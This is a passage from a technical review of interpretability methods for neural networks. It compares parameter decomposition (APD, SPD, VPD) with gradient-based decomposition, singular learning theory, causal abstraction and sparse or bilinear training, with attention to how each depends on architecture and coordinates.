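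Bushnaq and colleagues made this change for transformers. VPD gives each subcomponent a separate importance at every token, so a text of 512 tokens requires almost 20 million importance values. Suppose a filter in a convolutional network detects vertical edges, and an image has one such edge, in a corner. With one mask for the whole image, the filter's importance would be 1 and the description wouldn't show where the network used it. A separate mask at every coordinate would show the location, because the importance would be 1 near the edge and 0 elsewhere.

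Separate masks weaken one argument for the method. Bushnaq and colleagues write that every combination of parts gives a set of weights that the original architecture could use, unlike the layers of a transcoder. This is true at any single token, but when the masks differ between tokens, the network applies different weights to each, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do. Similarly, a convolutional network with separate masks would no longer apply the same filter everywhere.

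The network that predicts importances also depends on the architecture. For example, Christensen and Riggs Smith added an attention layer to SPD's predictors. Whether the predictors for queries and keys need this layer depends on how the model represents word order. If the model adds position information to the activations at the start, the predictors receive slightly different inputs for two occurrences of the same word. Many recent models instead rotate the queries and keys after computing them, so in those models SPD's original predictors would have no information about position.

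For each token, VPD's predictor joins the input activations of all 24 matrices into one list of 27,648 numbers. This works because every layer has the same tokens. In a convolutional network that shrinks the image, the researcher would first have to match positions between layers, as they would for a crosscoder.

### What the decompositions leave whole

Braun and colleagues left the biases undecomposed only for simplicity. A bias acts like an extra column of the weight matrix that multiplies a constant input of 1, so APD could in theory decompose it like any other weight. They also left the embedding and unembedding of their compressed-computation networks undecomposed.

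VPD leaves out much more, since the 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, or 42 per cent. Nearly all the others are in the embedding matrix, which the model also uses as its unembedding. Each token uses only its own row of this matrix at the input, but the model uses every row at the output to score the possible next tokens. Anyone decomposing the matrix would have to decide whether a part that is off at the input must also be off at the output. The same question arises for other weights that a network uses more than once.

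The list of 24 matrices includes nothing from the normalisation steps either. When VPD masks other parts, these steps still run on the changed activations, whereas an attribution graph based on transcoders holds them fixed. Running them makes the test more realistic, but removing one part can then change the size of the inputs to all later parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket, a prediction to which it gave a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the circuit's three output subcomponents in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, while removing the other two lowered the probability only to 0.498. They think the main role of the subcomponent that mattered most is to set the typical size of the activations, which isn't specific to closing brackets.

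### Heads and rotations

VPD can split an attention layer's matrices without using heads, but its analysis of how the pieces interact does use them. To measure how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate

$$\|V_Q\|\,\big(U_Q^{h}\big)^\top R_\tau\, U_K^{h}\,\|V_K\|$$

for each head $h$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two tokens that are $\tau$ positions apart. Because of the rotation, the same pair can raise attention to the previous token and lower it to a token further back. They then use the average activations of the two subcomponents to determine whether the interaction normally raises or lowers attention. Finally, they standardise the results within each head, because each head applies its own softmax.

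This analysis would cover only a minority of the layers in some current models. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how the hybrid model Qwen3.6-27B moves information to the token where it gives its answer. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, and the rest are gated delta net layers, which update a recurrent state. In an object-tracking task, layers 39 and 48 made comparable contributions. Mazaheri could divide layer 39 into heads but could not do the same for layer 48, because it has a recurrent state. VPD could in principle split the matrices of both layers, but the formula above would apply only to layer 39.

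### The families tested so far

The main papers on APD, SPD and VPD report decompositions of two model families:

| Work | Networks decomposed | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues (APD) | Pentagon network and a larger version; one- and two-layer networks for 100 functions; a hand-built network | Fully connected |
| Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) | APD's toy networks and two harder variants | Fully connected |
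| *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (SPD) | Two-layer induction model; GPT-2 small on two sentences | Transformer |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (VPD) | Four-layer language model; two-layer model trained on simple stories | Transformer |

Bushnaq and colleagues cite the induction model to support their claim of generality. Together with VPD's own results, this is good evidence that one method can handle both attention and MLP layers, but little evidence that it can handle convolution, recurrence or routing. They still listed vision models as future work in April 2026. Christensen and Riggs Smith call for further benchmarks to establish whether the method works across architectures.

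### Convolution, recurrence and routing

Rank-one pieces exist only for matrices, and the weights of a convolutional layer form a larger array, so the researcher has to choose how to turn them into matrices. Take a simple filter for vertical edges:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A filter with nine weights, six of them nonzero, can count as one piece or six, depending on how the researcher arranges the weights into matrices. If the researcher writes them as a single row, which multiplies the nine numbers under the filter, the whole filter is one rank-one piece. If each position in the filter gets its own 1 × 1 matrix, the filter takes six pieces, one for each nonzero weight. The single row seems better because the six weights act together. But the decomposition method doesn't determine the arrangement, so the researcher has to choose it.

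Transformers involve a similar choice. VPD decomposes the query, key and value matrices separately, although all three take the same activations as input and some programs store them as one stacked matrix. If VPD decomposed the stacked matrix instead, a single rank-one piece could contribute to a query, a key and a value at once.

In a recurrent layer, a part's importance can depend on how many tokens in a row it is removed for. Suppose the layer keeps 0.99 of its state at each token, and two parts contribute 0.9 and 0.09 to this factor. Removing the second part at one token leaves 91 per cent of what the state would otherwise have been, and removing it at 100 consecutive tokens leaves less than 0.01 per cent. The masks at different tokens therefore can't be judged independently, and it may only become clear much later in the text whether the state mattered. VPD's predictor might handle this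 delay, because it reads later tokens as well as earlier ones.

It is also less clear what switching a part off should mean. Setting an MLP's weights to zero removes its effect, but an attention layer with no active queries or keys still attends to every token equally. For this reason, Christensen and Riggs Smith did not compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods. In Mamba, the state is multiplied at each step by $e^{\Delta A}$, where $A$ is a learned negative number and $\Delta$ is a positive step size computed from the input. Setting $A$ to zero makes this factor 1, so the state no longer fades.

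Bushnaq and colleagues see an advantage in removing weights rather than activations, because a researcher who removes activations has to choose what to replace them with, such as zero or an average. The Mamba example suggests that removing some weights requires a similar choice.

Routers create another problem, because a small change in their weights can abruptly change the output. Suppose a router sends each token to the expert with the highest score. Expert A scores 1.0, with 0.8 coming from one part of the router's weights and 0.2 from another, and expert B scores 0.9. Turning the second part down to 60 per cent lowers A's score to 0.92, and the token still goes to A. At 40 per cent, A's score falls to 0.88 and the token goes to B. An importance slightly above 0.5 would therefore be correct for the second part. But VPD's adversary follows gradients to find damaging masks, and they don't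 show when the router is about to switch experts.

A reader of Apollo Research's post asked whether mixture-of-experts models were already a very coarse form of parameter decomposition. One of the researchers partly agreed but pointed out two differences. APD's components can vary in size, whereas a designer fixes the size of the experts in advance. APD's components can also all be on together, whereas running all the experts at once would probably break the model. Experts therefore don't meet the requirement that unused parts be harmless.

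### Changing coordinates between two layers

Parameter decomposition can also depend on how a network of a given family arranges its weights. Take two adjacent weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with no nonlinearity between them. Replacing them with $MW_1$ and $W_2M^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the function unchanged. If the same change is made to each component, its pieces $P_{c,1}$ and $P_{c,2}$ become $MP_{c,1}$ and $P_{c,2}M^{-1}$. For any masks $\gamma_c$,

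$$\Big(\sum_c \gamma_c P_{c,2}M^{-1}\Big)\Big(\sum_c \gamma_c MP_{c,1}\Big)=\Big(\sum_c \gamma_c P_{c,2}\Big)\Big(\sum_c \gamma_c P_{c,1}\Big)$$

so every ablation has the same effect as before. The new components sum to the new weights, and their ranks stay the same, because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a rank.

However, the singular values do change. Splitting networks A and B from the first section, which both return two numbers unchanged, into one component per input number gives:

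| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1, first matrix | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Component 1, second matrix | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Component 2, first matrix | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Component 2, second matrix | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
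| Total rank of each component | 2 | 2 |
| APD's simplicity loss for each component ($p = 0.9$) | 2 | 2.37 |

The difference is much larger if $M$ multiplies everything by 10, which raises each component's simplicity loss from 2 to 8.07. With the same settings, APD would penalise the same components about four times as heavily, which could lead to a different decomposition. This change of scale is possible even with a ReLU between the matrices, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. A researcher could correct for a simple change of scale by first rescaling the network to a standard form, but a general $M$ would be harder to correct for.

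VPD is less sensitive to such changes because it has no Schatten norm. Its importance and frequency penalties depend only on which parts the network needs, and the equation shows that $M$ doesn't affect that. The remainder loss still depends on the coordinates. If a matrix grows tenfold, the same proportional error in reproducing it counts 100 times as much. Training could also produce a different decomposition, as it already does when researchers decompose the same network from different random starts.

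Mazaheri deals with the same problem in a matrix that summarises how the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the end. Another network could compute the same function with its residual stream scaled by a different factor at each layer, which would change this matrix by an arbitrary factor. Mazaheri therefore bases no claims on quantities that scale with the matrix, which rules out Schatten norms but allows rank.

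### Moving a computation to another layer

Rank has a separate problem when a computation moves between layers. Suppose a residual stream holds two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network has to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $x_2$. One neuron can do this by reading $x_1$ and writing the full result. Two neurons can also do it, each reading $x_1$ and writing half the result. The output is the same whether these two neurons are in the same layer or in different layers, because the first neuron leaves $x_1$ unchanged.

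The table gives the size of the component in each case. The last column uses the earlier figures of 10 bits to name a component and 8 bits for each unit of rank.

| Arrangement | Matrices used | Total rank | Bits per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Two neurons in one layer | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| One neuron in each of two layers | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The last two arrangements use the same number of neurons and the same weights, yet the total rank doubles when the neurons are in different layers. In a single layer, the two neurons share one input direction and one output direction, so each matrix has rank one. Across two layers, APD counts the same directions twice.

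This is why APD is biased towards fewer layers, as Braun and colleagues admit. The bias wouldn't necessarily stop APD from finding a component that spans several layers. In this example, describing the two halves as separate components would take 52 bits, so joining them still gives a shorter description. But anyone using description length to compare the two networks would wrongly conclude that the two-layer network does something more complicated. Braun and colleagues had only a speculative candidate for a measure that doesn't depend on layers.

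### Grouping rank-one parts

In SPD and VPD, each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so training doesn't need a penalty for spanning layers. Apollo Research had already planned to find rank-one pieces first and group them afterwards. It expected this to save computation, and had noticed that APD was more stable when the rank was limited. Because no subcomponent can initially cross from one matrix to another, recovering a mechanism that spans several matrices depends on the grouping step.

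In VPD, this step starts by rounding each importance to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.01. Each subcomponent begins as its own group, and a group counts as in use at a token if any of its members is. The procedure then joins groups two at a time to reduce

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which group $i$ is in use and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. At each step, the procedure ranks all possible pairs by how much joining them would lower the total. It then picks a pair at random, with a 63 per cent chance that it comes from the best five, so that an early choice is less likely to trap it in a poor grouping. It continues until a single group is left, and then goes back to the point where joining groups stopped lowering the total.

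Suppose two subcomponents are in use equally often, and a fraction $q$ of the uses of each coincide with uses of the other. If there are many groups, joining the two lowers the total when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, the limit on $\alpha$ is 6.6 when $q$ is 0.5 and 60 when $q$ is 0.9. If two subcomponents are always used together, joining them lowers the total for any $\alpha$, even if they are in different layers.

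Grouping therefore eases the layer problem in one respect. In the two-layer example, all four pieces would be used together, so they should end up in one group. But that group would still contain four pieces instead of two, so its measured size would depend on the layers.

The procedure compares uses only at the same token, so it can miss other mechanisms as well as induction. In the angle-bracket example, the text opens a bracket and then lists u and v. The circuit's third layer includes two query subcomponents at v and four key subcomponents at the bracket. These direct attention only together, but because they are used at different tokens, the procedure gives no basis for joining them. The same problem could arise in a later layer of a convolutional network that combines edges from neighbouring coordinates.

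In a mixture-of-experts model, even comparing different positions might not help. Two experts could contain copies of one mechanism, and the router might never send a token to both. The copies would then never be used together, so the procedure would leave them in separate groups, although an equivalent model without experts might need only one.

Grouping afterwards also makes the ablation test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose one mechanism writes a value in an early layer and erases it in a later layer on inputs where the value isn't needed. If the two pieces formed one component, the test would turn them down together and the output would barely change on those inputs, so the component could count as unimportant. VPD can turn off the erasing piece alone, which may change the output, so it may have to count both pieces as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes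 serious problems in practice, but they suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training.

### Comparing parts from different families

Even if a convolutional network and a transformer were both decomposed perfectly, their components would be hard to compare. The components would be lists of different lengths whose entries have unrelated meanings, so a researcher couldn't calculate their cosine similarity. Comparing the number of components would also be misleading, because the vertical-edge filter takes one component or six depending on how the researcher arranges its weights, and a computation spread over more layers takes more components.

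Researchers could instead run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the parts' importances, or remove each part and compare how the output changes. These comparisons require only that the networks share inputs and outputs. They also give better evidence than matching activations does, because they test whether a network uses a part. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input and still be unimportant if later parts suppress its effect.

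Matching importances at each position could still miss a shared mechanism. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Mamba stores the pair of tokens it needs for induction one token late, so a token-by-token comparison with a transformer might fail to match the parts that store the pair. Two image networks might also divide the picture into different positions. A researcher could compare each part's highest importance anywhere in the image, but would then lose track of where the network used that part.

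Backup copies would also make matching harder. Suppose one network has two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough, and another network has only one. In the first network, VPD needs to keep only one copy on for each input that requires the mechanism, so it might keep the first copy on for half of these inputs and the second on for the rest. Each copy would then match the single copy in the other network on only half of these inputs.

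Matching importances and effects, like matching features, would not show that two parts compute their results in the same way. VPD's attribution graphs show how strongly one part influences another, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a graph alone isn't enough to calculate the network's output, because it doesn't specify how parts combine at a nonlinearity. Two networks could therefore have matching graphs but combine the same intermediate results by different rules.

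## What other routes to a common framework have been proposed?

Parameter decomposition describes a network through the matrices that store its weights, so the description can change when the same computation is laid out differently. Some researchers instead study how the output responds to weight changes, or which weight changes have no effect. Others propose an algorithm, then test whether a network behaves like it, or train networks that are easier to decompose.

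### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They assume that, for any given input, many of a network's weights can be changed slightly without affecting the output. L3D looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that only a few are needed on each input to account for the weight changes that do affect the output.

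For every input $x$, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it, $y_r$, as a reference. It then computes the gradient

$$g = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which $D$ changes with that weight.

If a network with two weights outputs $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$ and $D$ is the squared error, the gradient for $w_i$ is $2(w_ix_i - r_i)\,x_i$, where $r_i$ is the reference value. On the input $(1, 0)$, the gradient for $w_2$ is zero whatever the reference is. Inputs with a single active feature therefore produce gradients along only two directions, which are the network's two mechanisms.

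In a larger network, L3D has to learn the directions. One matrix, $V_{\text{in}}$, turns the gradient into a short list of subnetwork strengths, and another, $V_{\text{out}}$, turns the list back into a gradient. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|g - V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\, V_{\text{in}}\, g\|}{\|g\|}$$

where $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest strengths, in these experiments the top 10 per cent in each batch. The procedure resembles a sparse autoencoder that runs on gradients instead of activations.

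The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the subnetworks. Each has length one and no preferred sign. They don't have to sum to the network's weights, so L3D gives up parameter faithfulness. It shows which changes to the weights would affect which inputs, but unlike APD, it doesn't divide the existing weights among mechanisms.

| Network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon network | 5 | 19% |
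| Linear mixing of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs, computed over 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of a small language model | 100 | 40% |
| One convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

In the pentagon network, each subnetwork matched the encoding and decoding of one feature. In the mixing network, the subnetworks had to share weights, and the mixing coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues derived from them agreed well with the true ones ($R^2$ of 0.92). They also trained a network on 30 inputs in six groups, with the five inputs in a group always on or off together. L3D could use eight subnetworks but used only six, one for each group.

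The network that squares its inputs was the hardest toy model. Each subnetwork followed one input through all four hidden layers, so L3D can find parts that span layers. Chrisman and colleagues think the 10 per cent rule probably caused much of the 32 per cent error, since it allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average. Adding more subnetworks reduced the error.

The results on real models are mostly qualitative. In the attention block, one subnetwork mainly affected the word after "Once upon", another the word after "Thank", and another the second name after "Lily and". The convolutional block had subnetworks for animal faces, colours and backgrounds, but many others were harder to interpret, and about 40 per cent were never active.

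The convolutional result matters because the main papers on APD and its successors report no decomposition of a convolutional network. L3D also uses the Tucker decomposition, which extends the idea of low rank to arrays with more than two dimensions, so it doesn't need to flatten each filter into a matrix. The researcher still chooses how far to compress each dimension. In MobileNet's 5 × 5 filters, Chrisman and colleagues compressed the channels to about a tenth and left the 25 positions uncompressed.

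L3D does worse on invariance. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it makes the gradients for the incoming weights 10 times smaller and those for the outgoing weights 10 times larger. In the squared error, the outgoing weights then count 10,000 times as much relative to the incoming ones as before, so L3D could find different subnetworks.

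A more basic objection is that gradients describe only small changes, a weakness that APD's attributions shared. Chrisman and colleagues reply that steering and other methods based on local approximations work surprisingly well on current models. When they moved the squaring network's weights a long way along one subnetwork at a time, mainly the relevant output changed, and the other outputs changed noticeably only at larger distances. However, they reported such interventions only for toy networks. They also suspect that local approximations work because large models have more weights than they need, which might not be true of models trained with future methods.

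### Weight changes that leave the loss unchanged

A network is degenerate if its weights can change in some directions without raising the loss. In 2024, Bushnaq and several colleagues who later developed APD argued that this freedom hides a network's structure. For example, if two neurons in a layer always have the same activation, weights that act only on the difference between them have no effect. They proposed rewriting each layer's activations in coordinates that leave out such irrelevant directions and make the interactions between neighbouring layers sparse.

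The practical version is called the local interaction basis. On a modular-addition network and an image classifier, it gave sparser interactions than principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing coordinates. It brought no substantial improvement on language models. Superposition may be one reason. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, and a basis, like SVD, can't provide a separate direction for each one.

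Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy without choosing coordinates for the activations. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain it with a loss that depends on two weight changes, $u$ and $v$:

$$K(u, v) = (u+v)^2$$

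Changes that cancel each other leave the loss at zero. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip, and dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 makes the strip 10 times narrower. Its area is therefore proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the exponent, 1/2, is $\lambda$. If the loss were $u^2 + v^2$ instead, the region would be a disc. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 would then make the area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda$ would be 1.

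In larger networks, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, each direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and each direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. So the coefficient measures how many directions the data constrain, and how tightly.

This measures size more consistently than rank does when a computation moves between layers. In the earlier example, a network adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $x_2$ with either one neuron or two. With one neuron, the product of its reading and writing weights must equal 1. With two, the sum of the two products must equal 1, whether or not the neurons are in the same layer. If we count only those weights, each arrangement has one constraint, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 in every case. At least in this example, the coefficient avoids APD's bias towards fewer layers.

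### What survives a change of coordinates

The local learning coefficient doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of the weights' coordinates. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a limited factor, which doesn't affect the exponent that the coefficient measures. Many related quantities do depend on the coordinates. One is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction near the trained weights. The matrix's rank stays the same.

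Researchers also can't compute $\lambda$ exactly for a large network. They draw random weight settings near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and average the loss over the draws. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is

$$q = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, $r$ sets how far the draws may spread, and $\tau$ sets how strongly they favour a low loss. As $\tau$ grows, every constrained direction contributes close to 1/2. At lower values, the estimate also depends on how steep each direction is.

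Suppose a network stores the first weight of the example at a tenth of its former size and compensates elsewhere. The loss becomes $(10u+v)^2$, and the quantities change as follows:

| Quantity | $(u+v)^2$ | $(10u+v)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of the Fisher matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the Fisher matrix | 4 | 202 |
| Estimate with $\tau r^2 = 0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.48 |
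| Estimate with $\tau r^2 = 10$ | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The estimate is therefore only nearly invariant, and only when the sampling settings suit the network. On Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they kept the weights close enough to their original values to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the distribution they had assumed in advance. They therefore restricted the sampler to a region where the predictions stay the same, and expressed each weight in units of the typical size of its array. This rescaling cancels a uniform change of scale but not a general change of coordinates.

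### Comparing geometry with causal effects

Ji and colleagues tested whether these measurements agree with the results of interventions. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts the next closing bracket in nested brackets. The model's accuracy is 59.5 per cent, and 77 per cent of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal too. The researchers used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit, then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

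When the Fisher trace of a component rose or fell between two checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change in the same direction (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a model-wide trend, so it is weak evidence about any single component. The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of circuit components after they had formed. Interactions in the loss between pairs of components also tracked how the effect of removing both differed from the effects of removing each alone.

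The definitions apply to the weights of any architecture, but for the experiment Ji and colleagues had to choose architectural units (heads and MLPs) before they could measure anything. One number per component also can't show where a mechanism begins or ends. They argue that the measurements are still useful because a computer can repeat them for every component throughout training. A sudden change could then show researchers where a mechanism is forming.

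A related line of work measures susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a network respond to a small shift in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the idea on a transformer with 3 million parameters. The attention heads' responses differed enough to distinguish groups of heads already known to work together. The main limitation was again the quality of the random sampling.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in Pythia-14M, and 50.8 per cent of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured the same patterns in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is promising for comparing networks from different families, because they can receive the same data. However, a cluster groups patterns by the responses they produce, so it doesn't identify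 the weights that compute those responses.

*Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure and changes the data to change the network. Giving more or less weight to certain training examples made an induction circuit form earlier or later in a small language model. In a bracket-balancing task, targeting the local learning coefficients of two algorithms steered training towards one or the other. The coefficient can therefore distinguish some algorithms, though two different algorithms could have the same coefficient.

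### Testing a network against an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) represents the algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment gives every variable its own set of neurons and a map from their activations to the variable's value. It leaves out neurons that match no variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change to the neurons.

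In one example task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could compute one variable for each pair, recording whether it matches, and then compare the two variables. For the base input A, A, B, B, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. In the source input A, C, B, B, the first pair doesn't match. If a researcher copies the first variable's value from the source into the base, the algorithm's answer becomes no.

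The researcher then does the same in the network, running it on the base input but replacing the activations for the first variable with those from the source input. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Variables often don't line up with separate sets of neurons, so distributed alignment search learns new coordinates for a layer and swaps values in those coordinates instead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an experiment on the four-object task in which researchers found no alignment with the neurons themselves, but found one after rotating a hidden layer.

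This test assumes little about the architecture, only that the researcher can replace the network's intermediate values. The same algorithm could therefore serve as a standard for a convolutional network, a transformer and a state space model. Geiger and colleagues also show that activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods fit into the same theory.

Causal abstraction requires the researcher to supply the algorithm, choose the layer and decide how many dimensions each variable gets, so it does not find a network's parts. If the test fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the variable may be represented elsewhere in the network. The method is therefore better suited to checking an explanation that came from a decomposition than to producing the explanation.

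Its results also depend on which new coordinates the researcher allows. Networks A and B from the first section both return two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unchanged. Network A's hidden state is $(x_1, x_2)$, and network B's is $(x_1 + x_2, x_2)$. Suppose the base input is $(0, 1)$, the source is $(1, 0)$ and the researcher wants to copy only $x_1$ from the source, which should change the output to $(1, 1)$. Copying the first hidden number achieves this in network A. In network B, that number is 1 for both inputs, so copying it leaves the output at $(0, 1)$.

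No rotation solves the problem, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ move network B's hidden state in directions that aren't perpendicular. An invertible linear map could make them perpendicular, so an invariant test would need to allow more than rotations. But allowing more maps also makes it easier to pass the test for the wrong reason.

### Maps that make every network pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the maps, the test becomes trivial. Any network that solves a task then counts as an implementation of any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

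- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct trace, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations. It can then perform the algorithm's computation itself, by rearranging the possible activations so that each swap produces activations that lead to the required answer.

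Experiments showed that training can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately.

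Linear maps followed the network's real ability more closely. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. The nonlinear maps also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. This suggests that a useful map should work on new inputs, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps.

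*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but distinguishes implementation from explanation. On this view, an arbitrary map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, which requires a map that fits how the network works.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the method depend on the architecture again. The same work predicts that the right restrictions on maps will differ between kinds of system and between tasks. It cites small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A linear map can't separate two symbols that share a direction, so a test limited to linear maps could miss variables that such a network uses. If each family needs its own class of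 maps, causal abstraction is less of a common framework than its definition suggests.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove every false positive either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. In this example, the gender value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that each combine both values.

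Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man raises the verb value from −1 to 1. The model then predicts "are" instead of "is", as if gender determined the verb, although the model has no such pathway in normal operation. The researchers found features of this kind in pretrained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

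### Training networks that are easier to decompose

Another option is to change the network so that simpler methods can explain it. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues studied bilinear MLPs, which are gated MLPs without the function $\sigma$. Each neuron just multiplies two readings of its input, so any output of the layer, or any chosen direction in the output, has the form

$$y = x^\top B\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot x)^2$$

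where $B$ is a symmetric matrix that the researcher can calculate from the weights. Its eigenvectors $v_k$ show which input directions matter, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ show how strongly. If the layer computes $x_1x_2$, for example, the two directions are the sum and the difference of the inputs, much as in the gated neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied. The calculation needs no data. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, a researcher has to know which neurons are on for a given input before treating the layer as linear.

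Pearce and colleagues found interpretable low-rank structure in image classifiers and small language models. The matrix $B$ depends only on the product of a neuron's two readings, so it stays the same if the first grows tenfold and the second shrinks tenfold. However, its eigenvectors still depend on the coordinates of the layer's input, and the method doesn't simplify attention.

This approach only works on networks with bilinear layers. Supporters can argue that these layers perform competitively, so designers could use them in new models without losing much. But explaining an existing model would still require retraining it with bilinear layers, and the retrained model might compute things differently from the original.

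In 2025, Gao and colleagues took a similar approach with weight-sparse transformers. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model to the parts needed for each of several simple tasks. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that matched recognizable concepts and had few connections between them.

One approach deals with invariance during training by favouring weights of zero. If networks A and B compute the same function, but A has four nonzero weights and B has six, this training would tend to produce a network like A, so the interpretability method doesn't have to recognize that B is equivalent. Neurons also become better units of analysis because the training discourages spreading a simple computation over many of them.

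In principle, developers could also make the weights of a convolutional network or a state space model sparse, but Gao and colleagues used transformers in their experiments. They found that setting more weights to zero made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. They also reported preliminary results from adapting the method to explain existing dense models. If this adaptation works, the method would not be limited to models built to be interpretable.

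## What stands in the way of decomposing large transformers?

The transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD has four layers, with about 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. Qwen-3-8B, a mid-sized open language model, has about 7 billion weights in the corresponding matrices. When VPD's developers announced the method, they judged parameter decomposition more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. They are more guarded in the paper, where they call their model small and say that larger ones will require engineering improvements, probably along with better adversaries and importance predictors.

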